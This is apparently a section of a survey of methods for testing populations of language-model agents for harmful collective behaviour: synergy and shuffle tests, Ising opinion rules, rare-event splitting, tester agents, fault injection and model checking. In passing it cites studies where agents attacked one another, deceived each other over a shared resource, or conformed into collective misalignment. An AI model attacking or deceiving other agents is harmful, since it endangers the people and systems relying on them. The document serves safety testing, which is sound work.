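Synergy does not prove that the parts influence each other. Two people tossing coins on different continents produce one bit of synergy about whether their coins match. Group effects can also occur without synergy. When a population has agreed on a name, you can tell from any single agent what the others will say, which is pure redundancy. If all 40 runs end on M, as they did with Llama 3, the outcome never varies, so nothing can carry information about it, and the most dependable bias in the naming game would score zero. Riedl and Rosas's criterion fits a division of labour much better than it fits herding, and a safety tester probably worries more about herding.

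### Why testers shuffle the data

Estimates of mutual information from short runs come out too high. For example, the true mutual information between two unrelated pairs of coins is 0 bits. But if both pairs are tossed 20 times, some of the 16 possible combinations will turn up more often than others by chance, and the standard formula will give roughly a third of a bit.

A score can be checked by scrambling the data to destroy the relationship of interest, computing the score again, and repeating this a few hundred times. Only the amount by which the real score exceeds the scrambled ones counts. For example, *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) measured synergy between texts. The real pairings scored 0.32, which would have looked like a finding on its own, but randomly shuffled pairings scored 0.51. In the shuffled pairings, each text alone gave almost no information,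 so the method assigned whatever was left to synergy.

Which data to scramble depends on the rival explanation. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) keeps the overall cooperation rates but scrambles their order in time, which tests whether a match between two histories could be chance. Testing for a common cause requires a different scramble. If a simulator tells every agent "too high", they will all lower their guesses, and their moves will be correlated although none of them is attending to the others. Swapping the guesses among the agents within each round keeps that shared reaction and removes only the link between a guess and the agent that made it. If the swap doesn't lower the score, the score didn't depend on agents having distinct roles.

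### Ten agents guessing a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these methods to a game that researchers had already tried with people. Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to equal a hidden target. They cannot communicate, they don't know how many others there are, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents all guess at once, so they update synchronously.

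Agents that all reason alike usually cannot win. If the target is 123 and all ten agents guess 12, the total is 120. If they all then guess 13, the total is 130, and the group goes back and forth between the two, much like the agents that kept swapping servers. To reach 123, the group needs a split such as seven agents guessing 12 and three guessing 13.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts:

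- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the remaining range each time.
- The persona prompt added an invented character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- The third prompt combined a persona with an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind prompt, after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds.

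One test measured synergy in each pair of agents, using their current guesses to predict their next ones, and took the median over all pairs. Another looked at the group's error V, the distance between the total and the target:

S = I(V now; V next) − [ I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next) ]

Here Xₖ is agent k's guess. A positive S means that the group's error provides more information about its own future than the sum of what each guess provides separately. A negative S is inconclusive because the formula can subtract the same information more than once. For example, ten agents in perfect lockstep could each give the same 1 bit, and the formula would subtract it ten times, for a score of −9.

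Riedl reports emergence on both tests, but the evidence is uneven. On the group-error test, only 3.5% of individual groups scored significantly above their shuffled versions at the 5% level, fewer than would be expected by chance. The result is highly significant only when Riedl combines the p-values of many groups, though the 200 groups with any one prompt are enough. On the pair test, 32% of groups had significant scores. The share was lowest with the theory-of-mind prompt, at 18%, compared with 37% for the plain prompt.

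The choice of comparison can reverse the result. In one check, Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and repeated the pair test with two corrections. The figures are p-values, the probability of a score at least this high if there were no synergy.

| Correction | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each agent's steady trend over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
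| Subtract what simple range-halving agents would do | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl prefers the second correction because it removes what agents would do by following the feedback independently, and concludes that agents really complement each other only in the theory-of-mind groups. This preference is reasonable, but a p-value of 0.025 is modest evidence with this many tests.

The pair test can also find synergy between agents that have nothing to do with each other. If two agents ignore everything and each repeats its own last random move, each gives 1 bit about the pair's next moves, and together they give 2. Both of the redundancy rules in the experiment then count 1 bit as redundant and 1 bit as synergy. Shuffling helps only if it leaves each agent's own habits intact. Riedl's main text describes such a shuffle, but the appendix describes one that moves blocks of two rounds for all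 agents together, which also breaks up individual habits. Some of the measured synergy may therefore come from agents repeating themselves. The results for groups of Qwen3, one of four other models in the study, are consistent with this. They had by far the most significant scores on the pair test, and Riedl had told those agents to repeat their last guess whenever they noticed themselves reconsidering it, because they otherwise reasoned in endless loops.

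The theory-of-mind prompt most clearly affected alignment. The guesses of three agents gave significant information about the group's next error with this prompt, but not with the other two. This information was mostly redundant, since the third agent added almost nothing to the best pair. Agents also differed from each other more consistently, which is less surprising because the prompt asked them to complement the group.

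None of this made GPT-4.1 groups significantly more successful. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs a shared goal as well as different roles. The idea is plausible and agrees with research on human teams, but so far Riedl's evidence for it comes from a single game.

### Predicting a group from a rule for its members

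El and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts what each agent will do next. They simulated about 10,000 communities, mostly of 32 agents. Each agent had a persona and answered a question with two possible answers, either a competition maths problem or a political statement to agree or disagree with. For eight rounds, the agents sent each other two-sentence messages and then answered again. The researchers linked the agents in a network of friendly and unfriendly ties, and told each agent whether each message came from a source it tended to agree or disagree with.

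Their rule comes from the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. Write sⱼ for the current opinion of agent j, +1 or −1. The tie Jᵢⱼ is +1 if agents i and j are friendly, −1 if they are unfriendly, and 0 if they have no contact. Then

P(agent i holds +1 next) = σ( β × Σ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid σ turns any number into a probability. The number β is the strength of social pressure, and gᵢ is the agent's personal leaning on the question. Suppose an agent has three friendly neighbours and one unfriendly one, all holding +1. The signed sum is 3 − 1 = 2. With β = 0.5 and no leaning, the agent will hold +1 with probability σ(1), or 73%. A leaning of −1 would lower this to 50%.

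This version wrongly assumes that an unfriendly neighbour repels as strongly as a friendly one attracts. El and colleagues got much better predictions by giving friendly and unfriendly ties separate weights. They call this the three-coupling rule, though it is equivalent to a rule with two weights. In most cases, agents even moved slightly towards neighbours they supposedly tended to disagree with.

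Agents seldom change their opinions, so predicting no change is usually right. To correct for this, the researchers averaged the accuracy over four cases, in which agents switch to +1, switch to −1, stay at +1, or stay at −1. A prediction of no change for the next round then scores 50%. The table gives results for random networks and questions that the researchers had not used for fitting. The "average" rule ignores the network and assumes that every agent responds to the group's mean opinion.

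| Model | Questions | Next round: average | Next round: single β | Next round: separate weights | Whole run: average | Whole run: separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Political | 59.2% | 75.6% | 86.3% | 57.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | Political | 67.9% | 61.3% | 75.1% | 65.8% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Political | 65.6% | 60.3% | 78.8% | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Political | 53.6% | 51.6% | 80.8% | 57.4% | 69.5% |
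| GPT-4o-mini | Maths | 65.3% | 67.8% | 85.0% | 55.5% | 65.9% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | Maths | 72.7% | 59.7% | 80.8% | 68.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Maths | 73.4% | 49.8% | 85.2% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 64.5% | 50.6% | 76.4% | 60.5% | 60.8% |

The rule predicts the next round well when it has separate weights. With a single β, it is sometimes no better than guessing, and for models other than GPT-4o-mini it always predicts worse than the average rule. Forecasting the whole run from the initial opinions is much harder. On the maths questions, knowing the network barely improves these forecasts for Gemma and Llama.

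The rule also worked on kinds of network absent from the fitting data, such as square and triangular grids. In El and colleagues' tests of this with GPT-4o-mini, its next-round accuracy was between 85% and 98%. In a mixed community of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its next-round accuracy was 82% on political statements and 80% on maths. Over the whole run, however, the average rule was more accurate on maths in this community, at 70.9% against 67.4%.

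### When the agents stop moving in step

All of those communities updated synchronously. In an appendix, El and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini agents reconsider at independent random times, on average once every two rounds. On its turn, an agent reads the latest message from each neighbour, sends its current answer, and then reconsiders. If it changes its answer, its neighbours may keep reading the old one until its next turn. This is one of the few experiments here with both asynchronous updating and stale information.

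The researchers adapted the rule by adding a parameter for the share of agents that update in each round. They scored it by accuracy over the whole run, without the correction for agents that stay put.

| Questions and networks | "Opinions never change" | Synchronous rule | Adapted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, networks used for fitting | 78.3% | 66.0% | 80.4% |
| Political, new networks | 76.9% | 62.8% | 78.5% |
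| Maths, networks used for fitting | 64.3% | 54.9% | 65.3% |
| Maths, new networks | 65.0% | 54.7% | 65.9% |

El and colleagues report that the adapted rule beats every baseline, but it is only one or two percentage points more accurate than assuming that no agent changes its opinion. They chose plain accuracy because a forecast now also has to identify the agents that keep their opinions. That is a fair reason, but the scores cannot be compared with the synchronous ones, and they do not show how well the rule predicts changes of opinion. The rule may also be less accurate because it uses the neighbours' current opinions, whereas the agents respond to messages that may be out of date. The experiment used one model and ran each combination of question and network only once, so it is weak evidence that the same law holds for agents acting asynchronously.

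### What the fitted rule explains

A rule that fits the data well can help explain why groups behave as they do. Conviction rose over the rounds in every setting, and groups moved from indifference to consensus more often than to a lasting split. In the fitted rule, friendly ties bring opinions together much more strongly than unfriendly ties drive them apart, so little keeps two opposed camps divided. The researchers also varied the amount of randomness in the rule and found that the real communities were always below the level at which groups stop settling on an opinion. However, they calculated this from the fitted rule and did not change the randomness of the agents themselves to test whether the groups would stop settling.

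On maths questions, groups switched from the wrong answer to the correct one more often than the reverse, and neighbours with the correct answer had more influence. The rule cannot explain that influence, because it reduces every message to +1 or −1. The arguments for correct answers may have been better. On political statements, the share of groups leaning right-wing rose in three of the four models, from 75% to 96% with Gemma. Llama's groups drifted towards one of the two answer labels on the maths questions even though each label was correct equally often, so net opinion can drift for reasons unrelated to what the agents are discussing.

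The rule predicts the mix of outcomes across groups better than the outcome of a single group. When El and colleagues used it to simulate new runs, the shares of groups that kept their majority, switched or stayed split differed from the real shares by an average of about three percentage points for maths and five for politics. Identical groups often ended differently when rerun, which limits how well any rule could predict a single run.

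Some of the fit comes from the experiment's design. Opinions had only two values, the networks never changed, and influence always ran equally in both directions. The researchers also picked the questions on which agents' answers varied most, because the other questions would have produced little change to predict. Most importantly, the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, which favoured a rule that uses only current opinions. In the naming game, the bias came from how agents reacted to two mismatches in a row, which this rule cannot represent.

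Similar formulas fit other populations. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) fits a curve of the same shape to groups of 20 to 500 agents, using only the average opinion. The pull of the majority stayed the same or grew with group size, while the models' own bias tended to shrink. Achitouv, Chavalarias and Lahoche (2026), in *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model*, found that an Ising rule also describes a year of opinion changes among people in the climate debate on Twitter. People and language models surely don't form opinions in the same way, so the fit is little evidence of what goes on inside an agent. Its main use for testers is to simulate thousands of hypothetical groups with very little computation, so that they can choose the few worth simulating with real models.

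## How can testers search for harmful collective behaviour?

Suppose a tester runs a population 300 times, with new random draws each time, and nothing goes wrong. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

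The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate may still be 1%. At that rate, a system that runs a thousand times a day would fail about ten times a day.

Experiments with language models usually have far fewer runs. Telling the philosophers in Hasan and BusiReddyGari's benchmark to wait at random eliminated deadlock in 20 runs, but the true deadlock rate could still be 14%. Five of the eight models in Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent trials never attacked, but each had only about six trials, so any of them could still have an attack rate of 39%.

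Measuring a rare failure takes even more runs than ruling it out. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) gives the typical relative error of plain random runs as 1/√(pn), where p is the probability of failure and n is the number of runs. For a failure with probability 1 in 10,000, an error of 10% requires a million runs. Even a million runs provide no evidence about conditions that the tester never tried. Testers therefore also use guided search, in which the results of earlier runs determine what to try next.

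### Tester agents that evolve

In 2006, Kidney and Denzinger, in *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS*, proposed putting extra agents into the environment to provoke the tested ones. The tester agents are very simple. Each follows a fixed script of actions, and an evolutionary algorithm improves the scripts:

1. The algorithm starts with a small collection of script sets. Each set contains one script for every tester agent.
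2. It runs each set against the tested agents and scores the run. If the unwanted behaviour occurs, the score is the number of steps it took. If not, the score adds up how far the run was from that behaviour after every step. Low scores are good.
3. It makes new sets from good ones, either by joining the beginning of one set to the end of another or by changing the actions at one point. Some changes target the moment just before a run moved away from the unwanted behaviour.
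4. The new sets replace the worst old ones, and the cycle repeats.

For asynchronous systems, each action in a script also has a waiting time, so the search can evolve the timing as well.

Kidney and Denzinger tried the method on a team of rescue robots that students had programmed for a course. The robots work in ARES 2, a simulated city after an earthquake, where some pieces of rubble move only if two or more robots dig in the same round. Two of the students' robots shared each world with two tester agents for 50 rounds. The researchers evolved one set of testers to help the students' team and another to hinder it. The table shows the points the students' team scored for rescuing survivors.

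| World | Alone | With a second copy of itself | With evolved helpers | With evolved opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Designed 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Designed 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Random 1 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Random 2 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Random 3 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

A low score is not necessarily a fault, since opponents could get in the way. But when Kidney and Denzinger watched the worst runs, in the first and third designed worlds, they saw the student robots behave strangely when a tester came near. The robots did not try to dig out survivors they could have reached alone, and after a while they stopped doing anything, although they had time and energy left. In the other worlds, the robots noticed that no help was coming and carried on by themselves.

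Each search took about five hours because one run lasted 200 seconds. The researchers did not try the same number of random scripts, so it is unclear how much evolution contributed. ARES 2 works in synchronous rounds, so the trial never used the waiting times.

A script that causes a failure proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is likely. If the search finds no failures, the 3/n bound does not apply, because the runs are not random samples of the conditions in which people will use the system.

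### Looking for abrupt changes

Three years earlier, Brueckner and Parunak had searched a simulation's settings for values at which the collective behaviour changes suddenly, in *Resource-Aware Exploration of the Emergent Dynamics of Simulated Systems*. Their example was graph colouring, in which each agent occupies one node of a network and picks one of a few colours, trying to differ from its neighbours, much as nearby radio stations need different frequencies. At fixed intervals, each agent reconsiders its colour with a certain probability. If it changes colour, it informs its neighbours, but the message takes time to arrive.

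When agents reconsider too often relative to the delay, they begin to thrash. An agent changes colour to resolve a conflict that its neighbour has already resolved, which brings the conflict back. The agents that kept swapping servers had the same problem. Brueckner and Parunak found that thrashing sets in abruptly. Near the critical setting, some runs thrash and others settle down, even with identical settings. A designer who wants the agents to decide as quickly as possible without thrashing needs to know the critical setting.

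A program can recognise the critical region from repeated runs at a single setting, because outcomes there are mixed. Brueckner and Parunak took one measurement per run, based on how undecided the agents were between colours. They sorted the measurements, took the gaps between neighbouring values, and divided the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. Six runs measuring 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20 have equal gaps and score 0. Six runs measuring 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 score about 1.9. However, runs measuring 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.82 get the same score, so a high score may come from a single outlying run.

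Several search programs then explore the settings in parallel. Each program either repeats the simulation at its current setting or moves to a neighbouring one. It is more likely to repeat the simulation if the current setting has a high score. When it moves, it tends to move towards high scores nearby and towards other programs that have found higher ones.

Brueckner and Parunak used this method to look for thrashing in a kind of network they had not yet examined, varying the number of nodes and the number of neighbours per node. A full sweep would have taken 121,810 runs. The search identified regions of high interest after 20,046 runs, about a sixth as many, and smaller sweeps confirmed an abrupt change there. Brueckner and Parunak expected a tuned version to need at most a tenth of the full effort, but they had not built one.

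An abrupt change may be harmless, and a population that behaves badly at every setting may never show one. The method also needs at least three runs per setting, which is expensive with language models. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a sweep with 20 agents that share a limited resource. The sweep combined different starting amounts of the resource with four rules that could be on or off, such as whether agents may deceive each other. The researchers ran each combination only once because of the cost. Single runs can help testers decide where to look, but they cannot reveal a setting at which only half the runs collapse.

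### Estimating a rare failure in stages

Splitting measures how often a failure would occur in ordinary use, which neither of these searches does, and it needs far fewer runs than plain repetition. Physicists developed it around 1950 to estimate how much radiation gets through a shield. Suppose a warehouse has a 1 in 10,000 chance per run of total gridlock, with 20 robots stuck at once. The tester defines four stages, at 5, 10, 15 and 20 stuck robots, and a run at one stage has about a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the next.

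1. Start 1,000 runs. About 100 reach the first stage. Save the complete state of each at that moment and drop the rest.
2. Copy the saved states until there are 1,000 again, and continue each copy with fresh random draws. About 100 reach the second stage.
3. Do the same for the third and fourth stages.
4. Multiply the four shares: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1/10,000.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (López, 2026) approximates the squared relative error of the estimate as the sum of (1 − p)/(pM) over the stages, where p is the probability of passing a stage and M is the number of runs in it. Here that is 4 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.036, a relative error of about 19%. Plain repetition would need roughly 280,000 complete runs to match that accuracy, compared with 4,000 partial ones. The approximation assumes that the stages are independent, but they are not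 quite, because copies of the same run share a history.

The stages have to meet several conditions:

- Every run that ends in failure must pass through all of them. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes the stages as gateways to the failure that runs reach much more often than the failure itself.
- The chance of passing each stage should be moderate. If it is tiny, perhaps no run gets through and the estimate is zero. If it is close to 1, the tester needs a great many stages. In a simplified analysis, L'Ecuyer and colleagues put the ideal at about 13.5%, so 1 in 10 is a good choice.
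- The simulator must be able to restart from a saved state with fresh randomness. For language-model agents, that state includes every agent's memory and all messages still on their way.
- Reaching a stage must make the failure itself more likely, whichever way the run got there.

The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. L'Ecuyer and colleagues illustrate it with customers who pass through two queues in a row, where the failure is an overflow of the second. The length of the second queue can be a poor measure of progress if the first queue is the slower one, though it seems an obvious choice. Overflows then usually happen when a crowd builds up in the first queue and moves on to the second. Copying runs as soon as the second queue grows favours those in which the first queue has just become shorter, and these seldom overflow. Splitting can then be less accurate than plain repetition.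 The number of stuck robots could be a poor measure for the same reason if gridlock usually starts with a crowd of robots that are still moving.

This problem is worse when failures can happen in several unrelated ways. Wadman, Crommelin and Frank (2014), in *A Separated Splitting Technique for Disconnected Rare Event Sets*, point out that the most likely route to an early stage may then differ greatly from the most likely route to the failure. They propose estimating the probability of each kind of failure separately.

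Splitting can save a lot of computation if the measure of progress is good. L'Ecuyer and colleagues tested a version of the two queues in which an overflow has a probability of about 1.3 in a billion, and splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of about ten million. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) applies splitting to two self-driving cars that move into the same middle lane from opposite sides. Only one car has information about the other's intentions, and that car can turn back if a collision seems close.

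*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often single language models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. The method works in nested stages, each of which keeps the prompts that led to the most extreme answers and looks for similar ones. The prompts come from a mathematical procedure, so the researchers warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use. The experiment also involved no interaction between agents. To apply the method to a population, a tester would need to measure the whole group's progress towards harmful behaviour, and many of the group measures described earlier could serve.

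### Disturbing the population on purpose

A tester who suspects a particular weakness can deliberately introduce a disturbance that might expose it. Ashery and colleagues did this when they added stubborn agents to the naming game. Other common disturbances are lost or late messages and sudden shortages. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions AgentSociety, a simulated society that researchers used to study the effects of shocks such as hurricanes.

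*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of message faults. The researchers dropped, delayed, replayed, shortened or altered messages between language-model agents working in small teams on 100 web, programming and office tasks. They paired every disturbed run with an undisturbed one that had the same task, model and team structure. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that helps with such comparisons by logging delayed messages in the same format as normal ones.

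Teams that worked in a simple chain succeeded in 3.3% of the disturbed runs, and teams under a supervisor in 3.2%. Chains with an extra line that took the worker's evidence straight to the agent making the final decision succeeded in 53.0%. This advantage is partly built into the test, because a fault in the last handoff affected only one of the two lines. When the fault affected an earlier message, the extra line made almost no difference. Still, adding the line made 19% to 27% of failed runs succeed, while switching to another model did so for at most 4.5%.

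The timing of the fault also mattered. On one set of tasks, agents that lost an observation halfway through could often look again. In 82 of 110 such runs with one model, the information arrived later, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs in which it never arrived all failed.

Some failures produced no error when the fault occurred. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the team carried on as though nothing had happened.

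| Disturbance | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Final handoff lost or past its deadline | 0% |

A tester who only deletes messages will therefore mostly see obvious failures. However, the figures depend on a strict definition of success, under which a team with the right answer could still fail for lack of evidence, as in one example where three required pieces had gone missing. The agents in these teams also mostly work one after another, so a late message delays the work but does not let a rival act first. The results are therefore weak evidence about populations that compete for a charging slot.

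Scarcity can affect different models in different ways. When Hansen and colleagues cut the number of jobs per round from 12 to 6, the two larger models shut down sooner, but the three small ones stayed active throughout and remained efficient. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares language-model populations that share a resource in harsh and rich environments, with ten trials per condition. Given more time to adapt, populations that started out altruistic sometimes harvested too little and starved, a failure that a tester looking only for greed would miss. Smaller models often survived longer if they started out selfish.

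Faulty agents are harder to generalise about. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that, across several network shapes, groups of language-model agents coped better with faulty members than groups of traditional agents did. But in the naming game, a single stubborn agent could overturn a convention when the others already leaned towards its choice.

### Failures that nobody described in advance

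One objection to these searches is that they find only behaviour that their scores measure. Testers have to decide beforehand what to count, such as survivors, stuck robots or missing evidence, and the most worrying collective behaviour may be something nobody thought of.

Kidney and Denzinger's tests of the student robots show that a score for bad outcomes can uncover causes nobody had imagined. Their score counted survivors and did not measure freezing, but freezing lost the robots points, so the search found runs in which people could see it. The search would not have uncovered a freeze that lost no points, and somebody still had to watch the runs.

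Testers can also reward a test for reaching new behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is bad. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 applications made of language-model agents. Its program reads an application's code and lists what each agent may do and the orders in which the agents may speak. It then varies the models, their randomness settings and, where the application allows it, the agents' starting order. The program is more likely to base further tests on variations that reach unvisited items on the list. Two language models compare the logs with the specification, one to report failures and the other to check those reports.

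FLARE found 61 failures. Five were crashes, 41 concerned an agent's own task or tools, and only 15 concerned the order of speaking or the end of the conversation. In a video-making application, for instance, the last agent could never finish because the rules forbade any agent to speak twice in a row. The older testing programs that Hui and colleagues used for comparison found only crashes, two to six each, although the best of them covered 87.4% of the permitted speaking orders, against FLARE's 96.9%. FLARE's advantage therefore seems to come more from recognising failures than from reaching them. Changing the judge from GPT-4.1 to Gemini 3 Pro also raised the number of failures other than crashes from 56 to 67.

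Novelty search needs no list of possible behaviours. The tester describes each run by a few numbers, and the search favours runs that lie far from all earlier ones. If d₁ to dₖ are the distances from a run to the k most similar runs so far, then

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Suppose robots use the same charging station, and the two numbers are the fraction of robots still operating at the end and their average distance from the station, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If all earlier runs ended near (1.0, 0.3), a run that ends at (0.5, 0.1) has a novelty of about 0.54. The search will try more variations of that run, even if nobody had expected half the robots to lose power next to the station.

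Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, used novelty search to evolve programs for simulated robot swarms that had to gather in one place or share a recharging station. The search found a wide variety of solutions and did not get stuck where an ordinary score rewarded steps that did not lead to a solution. A tester looking for faults would instead keep the robots' programs fixed and vary the starting positions, delays and disturbances.

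Most new behaviour is harmless, so people or another program must still sort through the results. The numbers testers choose to record also limit what counts as new. If testers record how many robots keep running but not how long each one waits, a run in which one robot waits far longer than the rest can look the same as one in which all take fair turns.

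## Can every possible order of events be checked?

Random runs and guided searches leave most orders of events untried. An interleaving is one possible order in which the steps of several agents can occur, with each agent's own steps staying in sequence. For n agents with m steps each, the number of interleavings is

(nm)! / (m!)ⁿ

The numerator counts all arrangements of the steps, and dividing by the denominator leaves only those that keep each agent's own steps in their fixed order.

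| Agents | Steps each | Interleavings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,680 |
| 5 | 4 | About 306 billion |

A simulator that ran a thousand interleavings per second would need almost ten years for the last row.

Many of these interleavings must produce the same result. If one agent edits its private notes while another writes to a shared file, swapping the two steps changes nothing. Partial-order reduction groups interleavings that differ only by such swaps and tests one from each group. If each of the five agents uses shared data in only one of its four steps, only the order of those five steps matters, which leaves 5! = 120 cases. If each uses shared data in two steps, 10!/2⁵ = 113,400 cases remain.

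### How a shared file loses an edit

Suppose that agents A and B work on the same file. A speeds up one function and B fixes a bug in another. Each reads the file, edits its own copy and writes the whole file back. The editing step is private, so the 20 interleavings reduce to six orders of reads and writes:

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | Both edits survive |
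| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | Both edits survive |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | A's edit is lost |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | A's edit is lost |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | B's edit is lost |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | B's edit is lost |

This failure is called a lost update. Both edits survive only if one agent finishes before the other starts, so 18 of the original 20 interleavings fail. With three agents, all edits survive in only 6 of the 1,680.

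These counts are not probabilities, because the chance of an overlap also depends on how long each agent takes from reading the file to writing it. Suppose each agent edits the file once an hour, starting at a random moment. If an ordinary program needs 50 milliseconds from reading to writing, two such programs overlap about once in 36,000 hours. If a language-model agent needs a minute, two agents overlap about once in 30 hours, and with ten agents the chance that at least two overlap in a given hour is about 80%.

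This difference in speed is central to *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that many failures people blame on poor communication between agents are really conflicts over shared data. They also expect that better models won't solve the problem, because with enough agents a conflict is nearly certain, however capable each one is. A careful model could reread the file just before writing, but this only shortens the time in which a conflict can occur.

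### Exploring every state

Model checking explores all the states that a simplified model of the system can reach. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Start from the initial state, which contains everything the model tracks.
2. Work out every step that any agent could take next, and the state each step leads to.
3. Drop the states already seen, and repeat with the new ones.
4. Stop when there are no new states, or when a state violates the specification. In the second case, print the steps that led there.

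This takes less work than running every interleaving, because many of them pass through the same states. If a state recorded only how far each of the five agents had got, there would be 5⁵ = 3,125 states for the 306 billion interleavings. But a real model must also record the data, and every additional agent multiplies the number of states. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) notes that this growth often makes model checking impractical beyond a few agents.

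Model checking can also handle runs that never end. If the number of states is finite, an endless run must eventually revisit a state, so the checker can look for harmful loops.

### A robot that never catches up

*Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues) applied model checking to the alpha algorithm, a program that other researchers had already tested on real robots. Each robot drives forward and counts the robots within radio range. If the count falls below a threshold, it turns round. When it regains contact, it makes a random turn left or right. The specification requires that any robot that loses contact eventually regains it.

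The researchers put the robots on small grids whose opposite edges join up, and set the threshold to one neighbour.

| Activation schedule | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| All move together | Passes | Fails |
| Fixed turns | Fails | Fails |
| Each moves once per cycle, in any order | Fails | Fails |
| Any order, but nobody waits for ever | Fails | Fails |

In the checker's counterexample for three robots moving together, two robots drive north within range of each other while the third drives south. The third loses contact after one step, turns round and follows them north, but never catches up because all three move at the same speed. Dixon and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a simulation, and it matches a known flaw in the algorithm.

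The failures with two robots are less convincing because the last schedule lets one robot take hundreds of steps before the other moves. The researchers consider the synchronous model closest to the real robots, which collectively behave as if they were synchronised. Allowing every possible order can therefore produce false alarms, so a tester has to decide which orders are realistic.

An algorithm that fails with three robots may not fail with forty. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) looks for a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which adding more does not change the result of the check. Its model of the alpha algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid had 423 states with one robot, 177,243 with three and about 2.8 × 10³⁴ with five. The check with seven robots ran out of time. But the program found a cutoff of three, so the algorithm fails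 for every swarm of three or more robots in that model. The method requires identical and fairly simple agents, and some systems have no cutoff.

Another way to save work is to treat symmetric states as one. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) describes every robot's position relative to one reference robot, so moving the whole swarm across the grid does not create a new state. This cut one check of three robots from almost ten hours to seven minutes.

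Antuña and colleagues also wrote their own model of the alpha algorithm, with different rules for avoiding collisions. It passed with two robots taking fixed turns on a 5 by 5 grid, a case that fails in Dixon and colleagues' model. They left open whether either model was wrong. An exhaustive check gives a definite answer about the model, but checks of two reasonable models of the same robots can give opposite answers.

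### Sampling with a known margin of error

Statistical model checking gives up on covering every state. It runs the simulation a finite number of times and uses statistics to estimate how likely the system is to meet the specification, as Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, explain. For a pass-or-fail specification, a standard bound on the number of independent runs is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

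where ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimated probability and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, 738 runs are enough. The number of agents and states does not appear in the formula. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (2026) adds that the method works directly on existing simulators, whereas even the probabilistic form of ordinary model checking has to explore the state space.

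The runs follow the simulator's activation schedule, so the estimate leaves out any order of events that the schedule never produces. A margin of 5 percentage points is also too wide to be useful for a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

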